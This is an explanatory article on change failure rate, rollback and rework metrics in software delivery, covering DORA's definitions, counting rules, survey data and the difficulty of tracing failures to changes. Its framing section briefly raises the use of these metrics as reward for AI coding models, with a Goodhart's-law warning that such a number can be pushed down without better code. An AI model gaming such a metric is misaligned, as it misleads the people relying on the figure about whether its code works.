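# Change failure rate and rollback metrics in software delivery, and their use as reward for AI-written code

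## How a code change reaches production and what happens when it fails

Software delivery is the work of getting changes to a program from the people who write them to production, the machines that serve its users. A deployment puts a version of the software into production, and the change failure rate is the share of deployments that cause a failure needing immediate repair. Related metrics count one kind of repair, most often the rollback, in which a team goes back to an earlier version. Managers use these metrics to see whether a team ships safely as well as quickly. The same metrics could also serve as a training signal for AI models that write code, and then it matters a good deal what they count and what they miss.

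### From the keyboard to the customer

Suppose a developer at an online shop is tidying up the payment page and rewrites the few lines that check a card's expiry date. She mistakenly numbers the months from 0 to 11, as some programming languages do, so the new code rejects every card that expires in December. If expiry dates are spread evenly over the year, one customer in twelve can't pay.

A cruder error would have crashed the program on the developer's own machine, and she would have fixed it immediately. Failures at that stage usually leave no record.

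She uploads the change for others to review. GitHub, where many developers keep their code, calls this a pull request, and Meta, the company behind Facebook, calls it a diff. A server builds the program with her change and runs automated tests, which give the program known inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A failing test would mark the change in red, link to a log, and normally block the change from going further. All the tests pass, however, because the shop's test card expires in June.

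Next, a colleague reviews the code. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how reviewers at Meta suggest improvements and the author submits revised versions until the reviewers approve or reject the diff. The review tool keeps the comments, so there is a written record of the faults reviewers spot. These faults don't count towards a production failure rate because no customer encountered them. The shop's reviewer finds the new code tidier than the old and approves it.

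The developer can now merge the change, which means adding it to the shared code base (Meta's engineers say "land"). Version control, the system that stores the history of the code, records who merged what and when. Two changes that each pass the tests alone may break the program together, and then somebody has to revert, or undo, one of them. The revert appears in the history even though no customer was affected, so not every revert is a production failure.

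Merged code may wait to be deployed. According to *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), a release typically bundles several saved changes, unless the organisation can release each change on its own. Suppose the expiry check goes out with six other changes as version 42. The deployment system logs the version and the time. If the new version fails to start, the log normally shows that too.

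Before releasing a new version to everyone, a careful team runs a canary, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with an evaluation of it. The servers or users that get the new version are the canary, and the rest are the control. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground, because gas overcame the birds first. Test environments never match production exactly and tests never cover every case, so some defects appear only under real traffic.

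In Google's example, a version fails 20% of the requests it receives. If it receives only 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, instead of 20%. At the shop, a 5% canary would mean that about 0.4% of all payments fail instead of about 8%. A fault this diluted barely shows in the overall error chart, so Google compares the canary's error rate with the control's. When the two differ too much, the system pauses the rollout and rolls back, or a person investigates.

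This works only if the canary measures the right thing for long enough. Google recommends giving it enough traffic to be representative, and points out that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary run during quiet hours can miss them. The shop's canary misses the fault because it monitors the status codes that web servers return. These are among the metrics Google prefers for its own example service, but a page that reads "card not accepted" still returns a success code. Only a count of completed payments would have exposed the fault.

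If the canary had stopped version 42, the deployment system would probably have recorded the stop, and the company would have had to decide whether a fault that reached only a few real customers counts as a production failure. This question comes up often where canaries are routine. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, by Dauginis and Chen, reports that over 80% of service releases at the delivery-kitchen company CloudKitchens go through a canary, and it recommends canaries as a guard against bad code now that AI writes more of it.

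So version 42 reaches everyone, and the shop now depends on monitoring, which automatically tracks errors, response times and, ideally, sales. Then an alert goes off, or customers start to report problems. Engineers will suspect the latest deployment first, since in Google's experience new program versions and configuration changes trigger most incidents.

An incident enters the official record only when somebody declares it. Meta calls such an incident a SEV, and Abreu and colleagues list the grounds for reporting one: a product's core function suffers with no workaround, numerous critical customer reports arrive about the same issue, or there is a serious problem with privacy, security, pricing or billing. A broken payment page would probably qualify at Meta. At a small company, an engineer might fix it in ten minutes and never file a report. The only evidence would then be some log lines,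 a few emailed complaints and any trace of the repair.

### Four ways to repair the same page

The quickest repair that needs no preparation in the code is often a rollback, which here means putting version 41 back. A Real Python tutorial shows a deployment history with the failing version listed beside the last good one, and a single command that swaps them in 18 seconds. Engineers can roll back before they understand the fault, but they still have to find it afterwards. Ganley, drawing on experience at Salesforce, writes in *Switch It Up!* that a release bundles several pull requests, and engineers must work out which of them did the damage. At the shop, the rollback has also removed six harmless changes from production. The faulty check is still in the shared code base, so the next release will bring it back unless someone removes it.

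A revert is a new change to the code base that undoes an earlier one, and it normally goes through tests, review and deployment like any other change. People use "revert" and "rollback" loosely as synonyms, but a rollback changes what is running without changing the code base. A revert doesn't affect customers until the next deployment.

The developer could also leave her new check in place and correct the month range, which is called a fix-forward. Engineers often call the correcting change a hotfix. A fix-forward is sometimes needed because going back doesn't help, though it sounds riskier because it means writing new code during an outage. The essay *You can’t have a rollback button* gives a short code example. A new version writes text into a cache (a store for quick access to data) where the program expects a number, and the program crashes. Putting the old version back produces the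 same crash because the bad value is still in the cache, so the developer has to write new code that can handle it. Similarly, if the shop's faulty check had also deleted saved cards with a December expiry date, version 41 would not have brought them back.

The fourth repair, turning off a feature flag, has to be prepared in advance. A feature flag is a setting that determines which of two pieces of code a running program uses. Ganley's team kept the old and new code side by side and stored the setting in a database, so an operator could switch back to the old code without a restart or a deployment. GitLab's *Feature Flags* explains that the company's engineers turn a flag off during an incident by typing a command into their chat system. If the shop's developer had put her new check behind a flag, the repair would take seconds.

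Here is the same payment fault under each repair:

| Repair | What the engineers do | New deployment? | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Put version 41 back | Yes, of an old version | An entry in the deployment history |
| Revert | Undo the expiry change and ship version 43 without it | Yes | A reverting change in version control, then an ordinary deployment |
| Fix-forward | Correct the month range and ship version 43 | Yes | A change and a deployment that look like any others, unless someone labels them a hotfix |
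| Flag | Switch the new check off | No | An entry in the flag tool's own log, if it keeps one |

Some feature flag tools log who changed a flag and when. Flagsmith's vendor page, *How to Build a Software Rollback Strategy for Your Deployments*, advertises such a log. The log is separate from the deployment history, so a script that reads only the deployment history will miss it.

The fault is identical in all four rows. A company that counts rollbacks would record a failure only in the first row, and one that counts reverts would record it only in the second. A team may also roll back at once, revert an hour later and release a corrected version the next day, so one fault can leave three records. Forsgren and colleagues used a broader measure. They asked people what percentage of changes degraded the service or needed remediation afterwards, and gave hotfixes, rollbacks, fix-forwards and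 patches as examples. Flags aren't among the examples, though a respondent could reasonably include them.

### Why anyone counts failures

That question comes from the surveys behind DORA, short for DevOps Research and Assessment, a research programme that studies how organisations deliver software. ("DevOps" joins development, the writing of software, with operations, the job of keeping it running.) DORA names Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim as its founders. The three joined forces in late 2013 to work with the software company Puppet on its 2014 *State of DevOps Report*, and DORA became part of Google Cloud in 2018. Its 2025 survey reached nearly 5,000 technology professionals, according to Salva (2025), in *How are developers using AI?*

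When a company rewards developers for throughput and operations staff for keeping systems up, developers throw poor code over what Forsgren and colleagues' book calls the "wall of confusion", and operations responds with painful approval procedures that slow everything down. Forsgren and colleagues wanted both groups to share measures of speed and stability. This would remove the reason for the conflict and show whether teams that got faster also caused more failures. They chose two measures of speed, the time from saved code to running code and the frequency of deployment, and two of stability, the time to restore service and the change failure rate.

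Teams used to measure the time between failures. In the *Feedback Loops* podcast, Forsgren, Humble and Chokshi (2018) point out that this makes a service that goes down once a year look excellent, even if the outage lasts three days and includes Black Friday. Humble describes the change failure rate as a measure of the quality of the process. When a deployment causes trouble, he says, perhaps the team tested too little, or tested in an environment too unlike production. The shop's June test card is a small example of too little testing.

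DORA's best-known finding is that speed and stability go together. In the 2017 survey, high performers deployed 46 times as often as low performers, and their changes were one-fifth as likely to fail. These figures are respondents' own estimates of their teams' performance, and the software author Martin Fowler, in his foreword to *Accelerate*, wonders how well the respondents represent the wider industry. The failure rate also hasn't always fit the pattern. In 2014 it did not correlate significantly with the other three measures, so DORA left it out of that year's definition of performance (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*). In 2016 the medium performers had a worse failure rate (31–45%) than the low performers (16–30%), and Forsgren and colleagues offer guesses but no firm explanation. A pattern across thousands of teams doesn't guarantee that a particular team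 will break less when it speeds up.

### The number as reward

In AI training, a reward is a number that the training process pushes a model to increase. A coding model gets a task and proposes a change, usually many alternative changes. Each one gets a score, for instance 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The training process then makes the behaviour behind the high-scoring attempts more likely, regardless of why they scored high. Training on production failures would mean basing the score on what happened after deployment, for instance by giving a low score to a change that was rolled back.

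In DORA's own guidance, *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey lists setting the metrics as a goal among the common pitfalls and cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Thoughtworks' *DORA metrics* recommends using them for team reflection and learning. A manager who doubts this month's figure can ask about the flag that someone switched off on Tuesday, but a training process that rewards the figure has no other information to check it against. A number designed to inform managers may no longer mean the same thing when a model is trained to improve it.

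## Defining and calculating the failure rate

DORA defines the change failure rate as the "ratio of deployments that require immediate intervention following a deployment". The intervention is likely to be a rollback or a hotfix, according to DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). The deployment rework rate is the share of deployments that nobody had planned and that the team made because of an incident in production. As formulas:

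- Change failure rate = deployments that needed immediate intervention ÷ all deployments
- Deployment rework rate = unplanned deployments made because of a production incident ÷ all deployments

The failure rate counts deployments that break something, and the rework rate counts deployments made to repair it. At the online shop, version 42, with its faulty expiry check, would count toward the failure rate, and version 43, which corrected the check, would count toward the rework rate. One can occur without the other. If the engineers resolve a failure by switching off a feature flag, there is no rework deployment. They might also rush out a fix for a two-year-old bug that has just taken the site down, which is rework without a recent failed deployment.

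DORA groups two of its five delivery metrics, the failure rate and the rework rate, under "instability". The other three come under "throughput": change lead time (from saving a change in version control to running it in production), deployment frequency, and failed deployment recovery time. Until 2024, recovery time was grouped with the failure rate as a measure of stability. DORA moved it in the same revision that introduced the rework rate, according to the analyst firm RedMonk (2025). Harvey explains in his history of the metrics that the researchers had come to see the failure rate as a proxy for the amount of rework a team must do, so they began asking about rework as well. Some pages still list "reliability" as the fifth metric, as DORA's own 2021 report did, but Harvey now calls that label inaccurate because reliability describes how well a team operates its software, not how well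 it delivers changes.

### One month, several failure rates

Applying either formula to a real log requires some decisions first. Suppose a service logs 100 deployments in a month, 90 planned and 10 unplanned fixes. Nine of the planned deployments fail, meaning that they make the service worse and the team has to step in immediately. Four of those nine failures become declared incidents. The canary stops two further releases, which never reach the deployment log. None of the ten fixes causes new problems.

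| Counting rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, any failure that needed intervention | 9 ÷ 100 | 9% |
| Failure rate, leaving out fix-only deployments | 9 ÷ 90 | 10% |
| Failure rate, adding the canary stops | 11 ÷ 102 | 10.8% |
| Failure rate, declared incidents only | 4 ÷ 100 | 4% |
| Rework rate | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |

The failure rate depends most on what counts as a failure. Counting every deployment that needed immediate intervention, as DORA does, gives 9%. Counting declared incidents gives 4%. Incidents are much easier to count because each one has a number, a date and usually a written account, but the rate then depends on the company's threshold for declaring them. If the company started declaring every failure, its rate would rise from 4% to 9% with no change in the software. Rollbacks are also easy to count. If three of the ten fixes were rollbacks and the other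 seven were new code, counting rollbacks would give 3%, and the rate would fall further if the team fixed forward more often.

The canary stops are harder to classify. A few customers got errors, and a person or an automated system had to remove the new version, so under a literal reading of the definition these look like failures. But the canary exists to catch such releases, and a team that adds one will see its failure rate go up if the stops count. Both positions are defensible. I would not defend adding the stops only to the numerator, which would give 11 ÷ 100, because a release that counts as a failure has to count as a deployment too. A company can also track canary stops separately to see whether fewer bad releases are being written or the canary is catching more of them.

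DORA's definition does not exclude fix-only deployments from the denominator. The argument for excluding them is that a fix exists only because something went wrong, yet each extra fix lowers the failure rate. If the team had needed 30 fixes for the same nine failures, its rate would have dropped to 9 ÷ 120, or 7.5%, provided that the extra fixes caused no further failures. But fixes can fail too, and people write them in a hurry. If two of the ten fixes had failed, the rate over all deployments would be 11%, while the rate over planned deployments would stay at 10% and leave out both failed fixes. Excluding fixes also requires somebody to label them. It seems better to keep them in and publish the rework rate next to the failure rate. With 30 fixes, the rework rate would be 30 ÷ 120, or 25%, so readers could see that the extra fixes had lowered the failure rate.

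The last decision is whether to count deployments or changes. Despite its name, the change failure rate is a rate per deployment. Suppose each planned deployment carries seven changes, as version 42 did, and each fix carries one. The month then contains 640 changes. If one bad change caused each of the nine failures, the rate per change is 9 ÷ 640, or 1.4%. To get that figure, the team has to link each incident to the specific change that caused it. A team that skips this work and marks every change in a failed deployment as bad would get 63 ÷ 640, or 9.8%.

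This matters when comparing a team with its own past. Harvey advises teams to make each change as small as possible, because small changes are easier to understand and to recover from. If the team deployed each of its 640 changes separately, with the same nine bad ones among them, its failure rate per deployment would fall from 9% to 1.4%, although the developers had written exactly the same code. Smaller deployments may also bring real gains, but part of the fall comes from dividing by a larger number of deployments.

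Pooling several services causes a similar problem. If a second service makes 900 deployments with nine failures, its rate is 1%, and the pooled rate is 18 ÷ 1,000, or 1.8%. A manager who sees only the pooled rate would have little idea that one service fails nine times as often as the other. Harvey recommends measuring one application or service at a time and warns against comparing very different ones, such as a mobile app and a mainframe system.

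### How Apache DevLake settles the choices

A company that uses a ready-made tool accepts the toolmaker's answers to these questions. Apache DevLake, for example, is an open-source program that collects records from the systems where companies build software and log problems, and uses them to create dashboards. Its *DORA* documentation includes the database query that calculates change failure rate, so anyone can check the answers its developers chose.

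The query selects only deployments with the environment "production" and the result "success". "Success" here means that the deployment process finished properly, though the new version may still have bugs. The failure rate therefore excludes deployments that crashed halfway from both its numerator and its denominator. It would probably exclude the two canary stops as well, unless the company's system records a stopped canary as a finished deployment.

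Next, the query groups deployments from the same pipeline (the automated steps that build and ship the software). GitLab and Bitbucket may log several deployments when one pipeline ships several saved changes. DevLake counts them as one and uses the finishing time of the last. Without this rule, a company whose pipelines each logged two deployments would count 200 deployments in our example month instead of 100, and its failure rate would fall from 9% to 4.5%.

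DevLake's query then looks for incidents linked to each deployment. A deployment with at least one linked incident counts as one failure, however many incidents it has. In DevLake's example, two out of five deployments cause incidents, so the rate is 40%. The documentation describes the metric as covering "incidents, rollbacks, or any type of production failure", but the query checks only for incidents, so a rollback doesn't count if nobody opened an incident for it.

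DevLake calculates the failure rate per deployment and includes fix-only deployments, since its query doesn't separate planned from unplanned work. So it would probably report 4% for the example month if it received data only on declared incidents.

Whoever configures DevLake decides which records count as declared incidents, so two companies running identical copies can measure different things. The records can come from PagerDuty, a service that alerts engineers on call, or from issue trackers such as Jira and GitHub, where teams record all sorts of work. If the team opens a ticket for each of the nine failures and the configuration includes those tickets, the same query gives 9%.

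DevLake's monthly failure rate can mislead readers in two ways. DevLake assigns a failure to the month in which the deployment finished, so an incident discovered in June can raise May's rate after the May report has gone out. Also, the query that rates a team's performance shows a warning if DevLake has collected no incidents, but the query for the monthly trend doesn't. A company that forgot to connect its incident tracker would see a flat line at 0%, as if no deployment had failed.

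### What DORA asks in its survey

DORA surveys people rather than collecting logs. In the form printed in DORA's *Survey Questions*, respondents estimate, for the main application or service they work on, what percentage of changes to production or releases to users lead to degraded service and then need remediation. For the rework rate, they estimate what percentage of deployments in the last six months were unplanned and "performed to address a user-facing bug in the application". They can answer both questions with any number from 0 to 100%, or say that they don't know. DORA later sorts these numbers into the bands shown in its published charts. For lead time, deployment frequency and recovery time, respondents instead choose from ready-made bands such as "less than one day".

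The questions are looser than the definitions. The failure question doesn't require immediate remediation, so a slowdown that the team fixed three weeks later could count. It also covers changes and releases as well as deployments, which could include switching on a feature flag. The rework question refers to a user-facing bug where the definition refers to an incident, and many such bugs never become incidents. The rework question also specifies a six-month period, whereas the failure question has no time limit.

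An engineer from our example service who remembers the four declared incidents might answer 5%. If she was on call that month and remembers being interrupted every few days, she might say 10% or 15%. She may also remember failures missing from the logs, such as a ten-minute fix that nobody wrote down. Survey figures could therefore be too high or too low relative to logs, and there is no standard way to convert one into the other. A company that still wants to compare itself with the survey should at least use its broad count, the 9%, because the 4% is based on a narrower definition of failure than DORA's survey question.

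DORA tells teams in its 2025 report that precision isn't always necessary and that they generally know how their metrics are moving. Harvey doubts that connecting several systems to get exact figures is worth the initial investment, and suggests starting with a conversation or DORA's short online questionnaire. This advice is sensible for a team deciding what to improve next, but less helpful to someone who has to decide whether a 6% failure rate is really better than 8%.

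### The 2025 distribution

These are the answers that respondents to the 2025 survey gave to the two questions. Each running total is the share of respondents who answered in that band or a lower one. Small mismatches come from rounding.

| Answer | Failure rate: respondents | Running total | Rework rate: respondents | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 2–4% | 8.1% | 16.7% | 5.8% | 12.8% |
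| 4–8% | 19.6% | 36.2% | 13.7% | 26.5% |
| 8–16% | 26.0% | 62.2% | 26.1% | 52.6% |
| 16–32% | 19.5% | 81.6% | 24.7% | 77.3% |
| 32–64% | 12.5% | 94.1% | 15.4% | 92.7% |
| Over 64% | 5.9% | 100% | 7.3% | 100% |

DORA's errata for the report correct a row label in the deployment frequency chart and several captions, but nothing in these two distributions.

The median respondent put both rates between 8% and 16%. Only one respondent in six reported a failure rate of 4% or lower, and more than a third reported a rate above 16%. These are shares of people, not teams, since several members of one team could have answered. I doubt the bottom row is entirely accurate, because it would mean that about one respondent in seventeen works on a service where nearly two-thirds or more of changes fail. Some of them may have misread the question, perhaps by entering a success rate, but we can't tell from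 the published figures.

Our example service falls in the same band as the middle respondent whether its rate is 9%, 10% or 10.8%, but the declared-incident rate of 4% would move it to the edge of the best sixth. Benchmarks from elsewhere can distort the comparison just as much. *State of AI impact in engineering Q2 report*, from DX, a company that sells engineering measurement, uses an industry benchmark of 4%. The example service's 9% is more than twice that benchmark but ordinary in DORA's survey. DX may count failures differently or have customers who fail less often. Either way, a benchmark is of little use to a team that doesn't know the counting rule behind it.

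### What became of "elite" and "low"

Dashboards still show DORA's four performance tiers (elite, high, medium and low), but the tiers never fitted the failure rate very well. In the 2021 benchmarks that Apache DevLake reproduces, elite performers had a failure rate of 0–15%, and the high, medium and low tiers all had the same range of 16–30%, so a team at 20% could have been in any of those three. The 2023 benchmarks were 5% for elite, 10% for high, 15% for medium and 64% for low. DevLake's developers found it difficult to place a team between 15% and 64%, so they drew their own boundaries and put everything above 15% in the low tier.

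Under those 2023 boundaries, the service in the example month is elite at a failure rate of 4%, high at 9% or 10%, and medium at 10.8%. Under the 2021 benchmarks, it is elite at all four rates.

The 2025 report no longer sorts teams into these tiers. DORA looked for groups of respondents with similar answers on eight factors, among them burnout, friction at work, product performance, throughput and instability, and it found seven team profiles:

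| Profile | Share of respondents | Stability of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational challenges | 10% | Notable problems |
| The legacy bottleneck | 11% | Frequent, significant problems |
| Constrained by process | 17% | Stable |
| High impact, low cadence | 7% | Highly unstable |
| Stable and methodical | 15% | Highly stable |
| Pragmatic performers | 20% | Stable |
| Harmonious high-achievers | 20% | Stable |

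None of the profiles has a failure-rate cutoff. Teams that are "constrained by process" have stable systems and high burnout, so a low failure rate doesn't distinguish them from the harmonious high-achievers. The "high impact, low cadence" teams have strong products but very unstable delivery. Managers can therefore no longer convert a failure rate directly into a grade. RedMonk would consider that an improvement, since it argues that many organisations had turned a descriptive model into a "prescriptive scorecard" that DORA never intended.

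The 2025 distribution remains the latest. In December 2025, DORA's website still referred to a coming 2026 survey (DORA, 2025). In early September 2026, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reported that DORA had just announced there would be no annual survey or report that year, because it wanted to work faster than a yearly cycle allows and to rely more on observation and interviews. Circei runs Waydev, which sells delivery metrics, and he tells readers to discount what vendors like him say about benchmarks now that the neutral comparison is gone. DORA did publish a 2026 report on the financial return from AI-assisted development, but it doesn't replace the annual survey. Google summarised that report's main findings in June, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026), an article in the Japanese trade press.

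DORA's report recommends comparing a service with its own past. A team can use almost any of the rules above for this, as long as it writes the rule down and recalculates earlier months whenever the rule changes. If the example service switched in July from counting all failures to counting only declared incidents, and didn't recalculate the earlier months, its chart would show the failure rate falling from 9% to 4% that month even though nothing had improved.

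## Tracing a production failure to the change that caused it

A failure rate of 9 in 100 deployments is correct only if someone has matched each failure to the deployment that caused it. Attribution is the decision that a particular change caused a particular failure. At the online shop, this would be easy if version 42 were the only change that morning. But suppose version 42 goes out at 9:00, the product catalogue team deploys at 11:40, and the alarm about lost payments goes off at 11:55, once enough customers with December cards have given up. The shop can blame the last deployment before the alarm, look for a written link between the incident and a change, or wait for experts to investigate. Blaming the last deployment would wrongly attribute the failure to the catalogue team's change.

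### Blaming the latest deployment

Attributing a failure to a change by timing requires only a deployment log and an alarm log, so a script can do it. A wrong guess during an outage leads to one needless rollback, but one recorded in a data set remains there as an incorrect label.

Kapel, Cruz and colleagues tested the method at ING, a Dutch bank with over 15,000 developers, in *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes* (2024). They took 153 incidents for which engineers had recorded which change caused them, and ranked the preceding changes to the same business application by how close in time they were to the incident. The nearest change was the cause in only 9.8% of cases, and in nearly two-thirds of cases the cause wasn't among the nearest five. All 153 incidents began within an hour of the change that caused them, but many other changes were recent too.

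In an earlier IBM study that Kapel and colleagues were replicating, the change nearest in time to the incident was the cause in 30% of cases. Kapel and colleagues attributed the difference between the two companies to the rapid pace of change at ING. If they are right, attribution by time becomes less accurate as a company deploys more often. The researchers did somewhat better when they ranked changes by other clues, such as whether the same team handled both the change and the incident, and how many words the two descriptions shared. The top-ranked change was the cause in 22.2% of cases at ING and 58% at IBM.

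The alarm may also come from a service that nobody changed, because a fault in one service can break another that depends on it. According to *ChangeRCA* (2024), existing tools for spotting defective changes have poor accuracy mainly because they do not account for how faults spread.

### Links that engineers write down

A recorded link is a note that connects a failure to a change, usually in an incident ticket or a revert message. At the bank ING, engineers enter the link by hand once they decide that a change led to an incident. Kapel, Cruz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts at the bank for *Enhancing Incident Management* and found a tension between resolving incidents fast and following procedure. An engineer who has just rushed to restore a payment system may well not record the link.

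Some existing links between incidents and changes are wrong. Of about 4,000 changes that appeared from ING's tickets to have caused incidents, roughly 700 were the fixes. An engineer who has just shipped a fix can easily enter its number in the ticket's change field. Many of these errors are also easy to catch, since a change that began after the incident can't have caused it.

In *Learning from Change*, Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) apply that filter to a later set of 175,000 changes at the bank, which they use to train a model to predict risk. They label a change as incident-causing if its number appears in a ticket's "Caused by Change" field or if the "Solution" field mentions it as the cause. The incident must also be in the top two of five priority levels. About 2.4% of the changes get the label. The rest count as harmless, including any that caused only a minor incident and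 any that caused a serious incident but were never linked to it.

In their 2024 study, Kapel and colleagues tried to fill in the missing links between incidents and changes with a method that compares their wording and gives more weight to rare words. It proposed about 13,000 new links, several times the number that engineers had recorded. Six engineers in one department reviewed 37 of the proposals and confirmed nine. One of the wrong links matched trouble accessing a machine to a change in the software that writes events to a message queue. A more elaborate method had done better on old data, where engineers had recorded 52% of the links it picked out, but engineers confirmed none of its 12 proposals. These samples are small and come from a single department, but they are a good reason to have people check a sample of machine-made links before calculating a rate from them.

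Firefox has unusually good records of which changes caused which bugs, because its bug tracker, Bugzilla, links each change to the issue it resolves and to the bugs it introduces. *RippleGUItester* (Su, Pradel and Chen, 2026) examined 97,347 changes merged between May 2019 and January 2025 and found that 11,910 (12.2%) were linked to a bug they had introduced. One of these changes corrected the address that Firefox's menu used to open the Passwords page, but made the page open in the wrong window when someone reached it from a pop-up. Another restored a missing scrollbar on the Settings page, but made the search box jump when a search found nothing.

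Su and colleagues call 12.2% a conservative estimate because some bugs are never discovered and others are never linked to the change that caused them. They are probably right, although wrong links like those at ING would inflate the figure. However, 12.2% is a rate of introduced bugs, including ones much less serious than an outage, such as the jumping search box, so it is not Firefox's change failure rate.

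A revert can usually be traced to the change it undoes because its commit message names that change. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, has a script that finds reverts by searching for two standard phrasings. The script's developer estimates in a code comment that it will catch "something like 80% of reverts" and warns that some will always need a person to identify them. One commit in the developer's sample reverted two changes, but its message identified the second only in shorthand.

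Even when the script finds a revert, the original change may not have been defective. *ReDef* (2025) used reverts from 22 software projects to build a collection of defective changes. It gave each revert message and the original change to the language model GPT-4o three times, asking whether the revert undid a new bug, undid a failed fix, or had some other purpose, such as formatting or policy. It kept only 3,164 of 6,257 candidates and dropped most of the others because their messages didn't give a clear enough reason. Reverts made up only about 13% of the fix-related changes in those projects.

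### Asking the experts

Meta reviews every SEV, and experts in the affected area identify what triggered it. Abreu and colleagues contrast this with the "rather noisy estimates" in nearly all published research, which usually works backwards from the change that fixed a problem. Meta's reviews traced 305 SEVs to one set of 181,052 diffs, a rate of 0.17%. Firefox's rate is about seventy times as high, and much of that gap must come from Firefox's figure counting any bug instead of only severe incidents.

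Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, also starts from incident reviews. After an incident, its engineers must write a Correction of Error report that documents the root cause and links the code responsible. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) began with 377 reports that blamed a change. The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to extract the references to code because teams had formatted the reports so differently. Experts then checked every link from 2024 by hand. The researchers kept the 40 software packages that appeared most often, which gave them 100 code reviews, and ended with 149 risky commits (saved changes) in three programming languages. Presumably some reviews covered more than one commit.

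Those 149 labels are probably among the best available. The 2,831 commits that the study treats as safe are less certain, because the experts checked only the commits that had been blamed for incidents. Kurup and colleagues acknowledge that not every faulty change leads to a report, and they put the share of production commits that cause a reported incident at about 5%. Since they picked the packages with the most incident-related reviews, the 149 labels may also overrepresent the kinds of fault that recur in those packages.

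Experts can also be wrong, or unable to decide. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of thirty incidents, describes engineers struggling to investigate complex systems in which one fault sets off others and diagnostic information is scattered across support tools. Expert review also takes time, so a company will normally reserve it for serious incidents. For the rest, it makes sense to use recorded links and have experts check a random sample, including some changes with no link.

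### Failures without a single culprit

Suppose a deployment carries 20 changes and crashes. If engineers can reproduce the crash in a test, they can build a version with only the first ten changes and see whether it still fails. They can keep halving the remaining candidates in the same way and will find the faulty change in at most five tests. Google does something similar before code reaches production. According to *What Breaks Google?* (Singh, 2023), the company doesn't have the resources to run every relevant test on every proposed change, so it runs the fuller tests on batches of merged changes and uses automated "culprit finders" to identify the change that made a test fail.

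This doesn't work for a production failure that engineers can't reproduce in a test. If nobody can tell which of the 20 changes caused the failure, the accurate record is one failed deployment with an unknown cause. Marking all 20 as bad would create up to 19 false labels, and giving each one-twentieth of the blame would still penalize the harmless changes, though by a smaller amount.

Halving also misleads when two changes fail only together. Suppose one developer at the shop renames the field that holds a customer's postcode, and another adds a delivery calculator that reads the old name. Each change works without the other. The search will identify whichever arrived second as the cause, but reverting either one will repair the page, so a successful revert doesn't prove that the reverted change was the faulty one. The record should name both changes and count one failure.

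Google's outage of June 2025 began when a policy change triggered a fault in code released two weeks earlier. According to the company's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes, Google released a new feature for checking usage limits on May 29 without proper error handling or a feature flag. The faulty code never ran during the region-by-region rollout because it needed a particular kind of policy change to activate it. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the policy change on June 12 contained unintended blank fields and that the program crashed repeatedly.

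Attribution by time would identify the policy change as the cause, and not the code. Both matter for preventing the next outage, because the code needed error handling and the policy data needed a check for blank fields. If the goal is to label code changes as good or bad, the May feature is the defective one. When an incident record has a single "cause" field, engineers have to choose between the feature and the policy change, and different engineers will probably choose differently.

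Sometimes engineers revert harmless code as a precaution. For example, they might see errors, revert the three latest changes, and find an hour later that the company's payment provider was down. A script that counts reverts would then record all three changes as failures. Automation can produce the same problem. Nickell (2024), in *SafeRevert*, asks how much evidence Google's testing system needs before it automatically reverts a suspected change. In an evaluation on 25,137 changes that had broken something, *SafeRevert* recommended reverting twice as many as a baseline method did. Any such system has to balance speed against the risk of reverting harmless changes. After a precautionary revert, someone should record whether the errors stopped and whether the same code was later released without trouble.

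Other failures are not caused by a faulty code change. Google Cloud (2026) traced an outage in its europe-west2 region to an external power disruption at a data centre. A planned exercise can also distort the count. Kapel and colleagues found that the ratio of incident-causing changes to other changes at ING, normally about 1%, reached 13% on November 6, 2022, because of a disaster recovery exercise, in which the bank simulates a major incident. A tracing method has to allow the answer "no change of ours", or it will attribute such failures to the nearest code change.

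### How long to wait

Attribution also depends on when someone looks. The observation window is the time after merging or deployment during which a failure or revert still counts against a change. Suppose the shop sells a monthly coffee subscription, and a developer changes the code that charges for it:

| Day | Date | What happens | Status of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | March 2 | The change reaches production | Too early to judge |
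| 7 | March 9 | Nothing has gone wrong | Good, under a 7-day window |
| 30 | April 1 | The monthly billing run uses the new code for the first time and charges some subscribers twice | Harmful, but nobody knows yet |
| 32 | April 3 | Customers complain and the shop declares an incident | Cause unknown |
| 41 | April 12 | A review identifies the change | Failed, if the window is still open |
| 60 | May 1 | The longer window closes | Failed, under a 60-day window |

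With a 30-day window, the change counts as a failure if the team dates the incident from the day the harm began, but as a success if the team uses the day it declared the incident. A 60-day window doesn't help if someone calculates the rate on day 35, before the review has finished.

Past delays between changes and incidents can help set the window, but they may make failures look faster than they are. At ING, 94% of linked incidents came within three days of the change, while at IBM 93% came within 15 days. These figures include only the incidents that somebody managed to link, and engineers are more likely to suspect a recent change than one from two months ago. When Kapel and colleagues needed examples of harmless changes, they counted a change as harmless after 14 days without an incident, because ING's rules require a change to be closed within 14 days of its planned end. The IBM study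 had used 30 days.

Reverts in the Linux kernel suggest how long the delay can be. For one class of patches, *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) found a median of 60 days between a patch's acceptance and its revert, counting only reverts that explicitly named the patch, so half of those patches would still have looked good at the end of a 60-day window. Linux is an extreme comparison for a web company, which deploys much faster and hears from its customers sooner. But Henderson, Dorward and colleagues (2023) note in *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* that bugs can go unnoticed for a while even inside a large company, and even when an existing test would catch them, because that test may run late.

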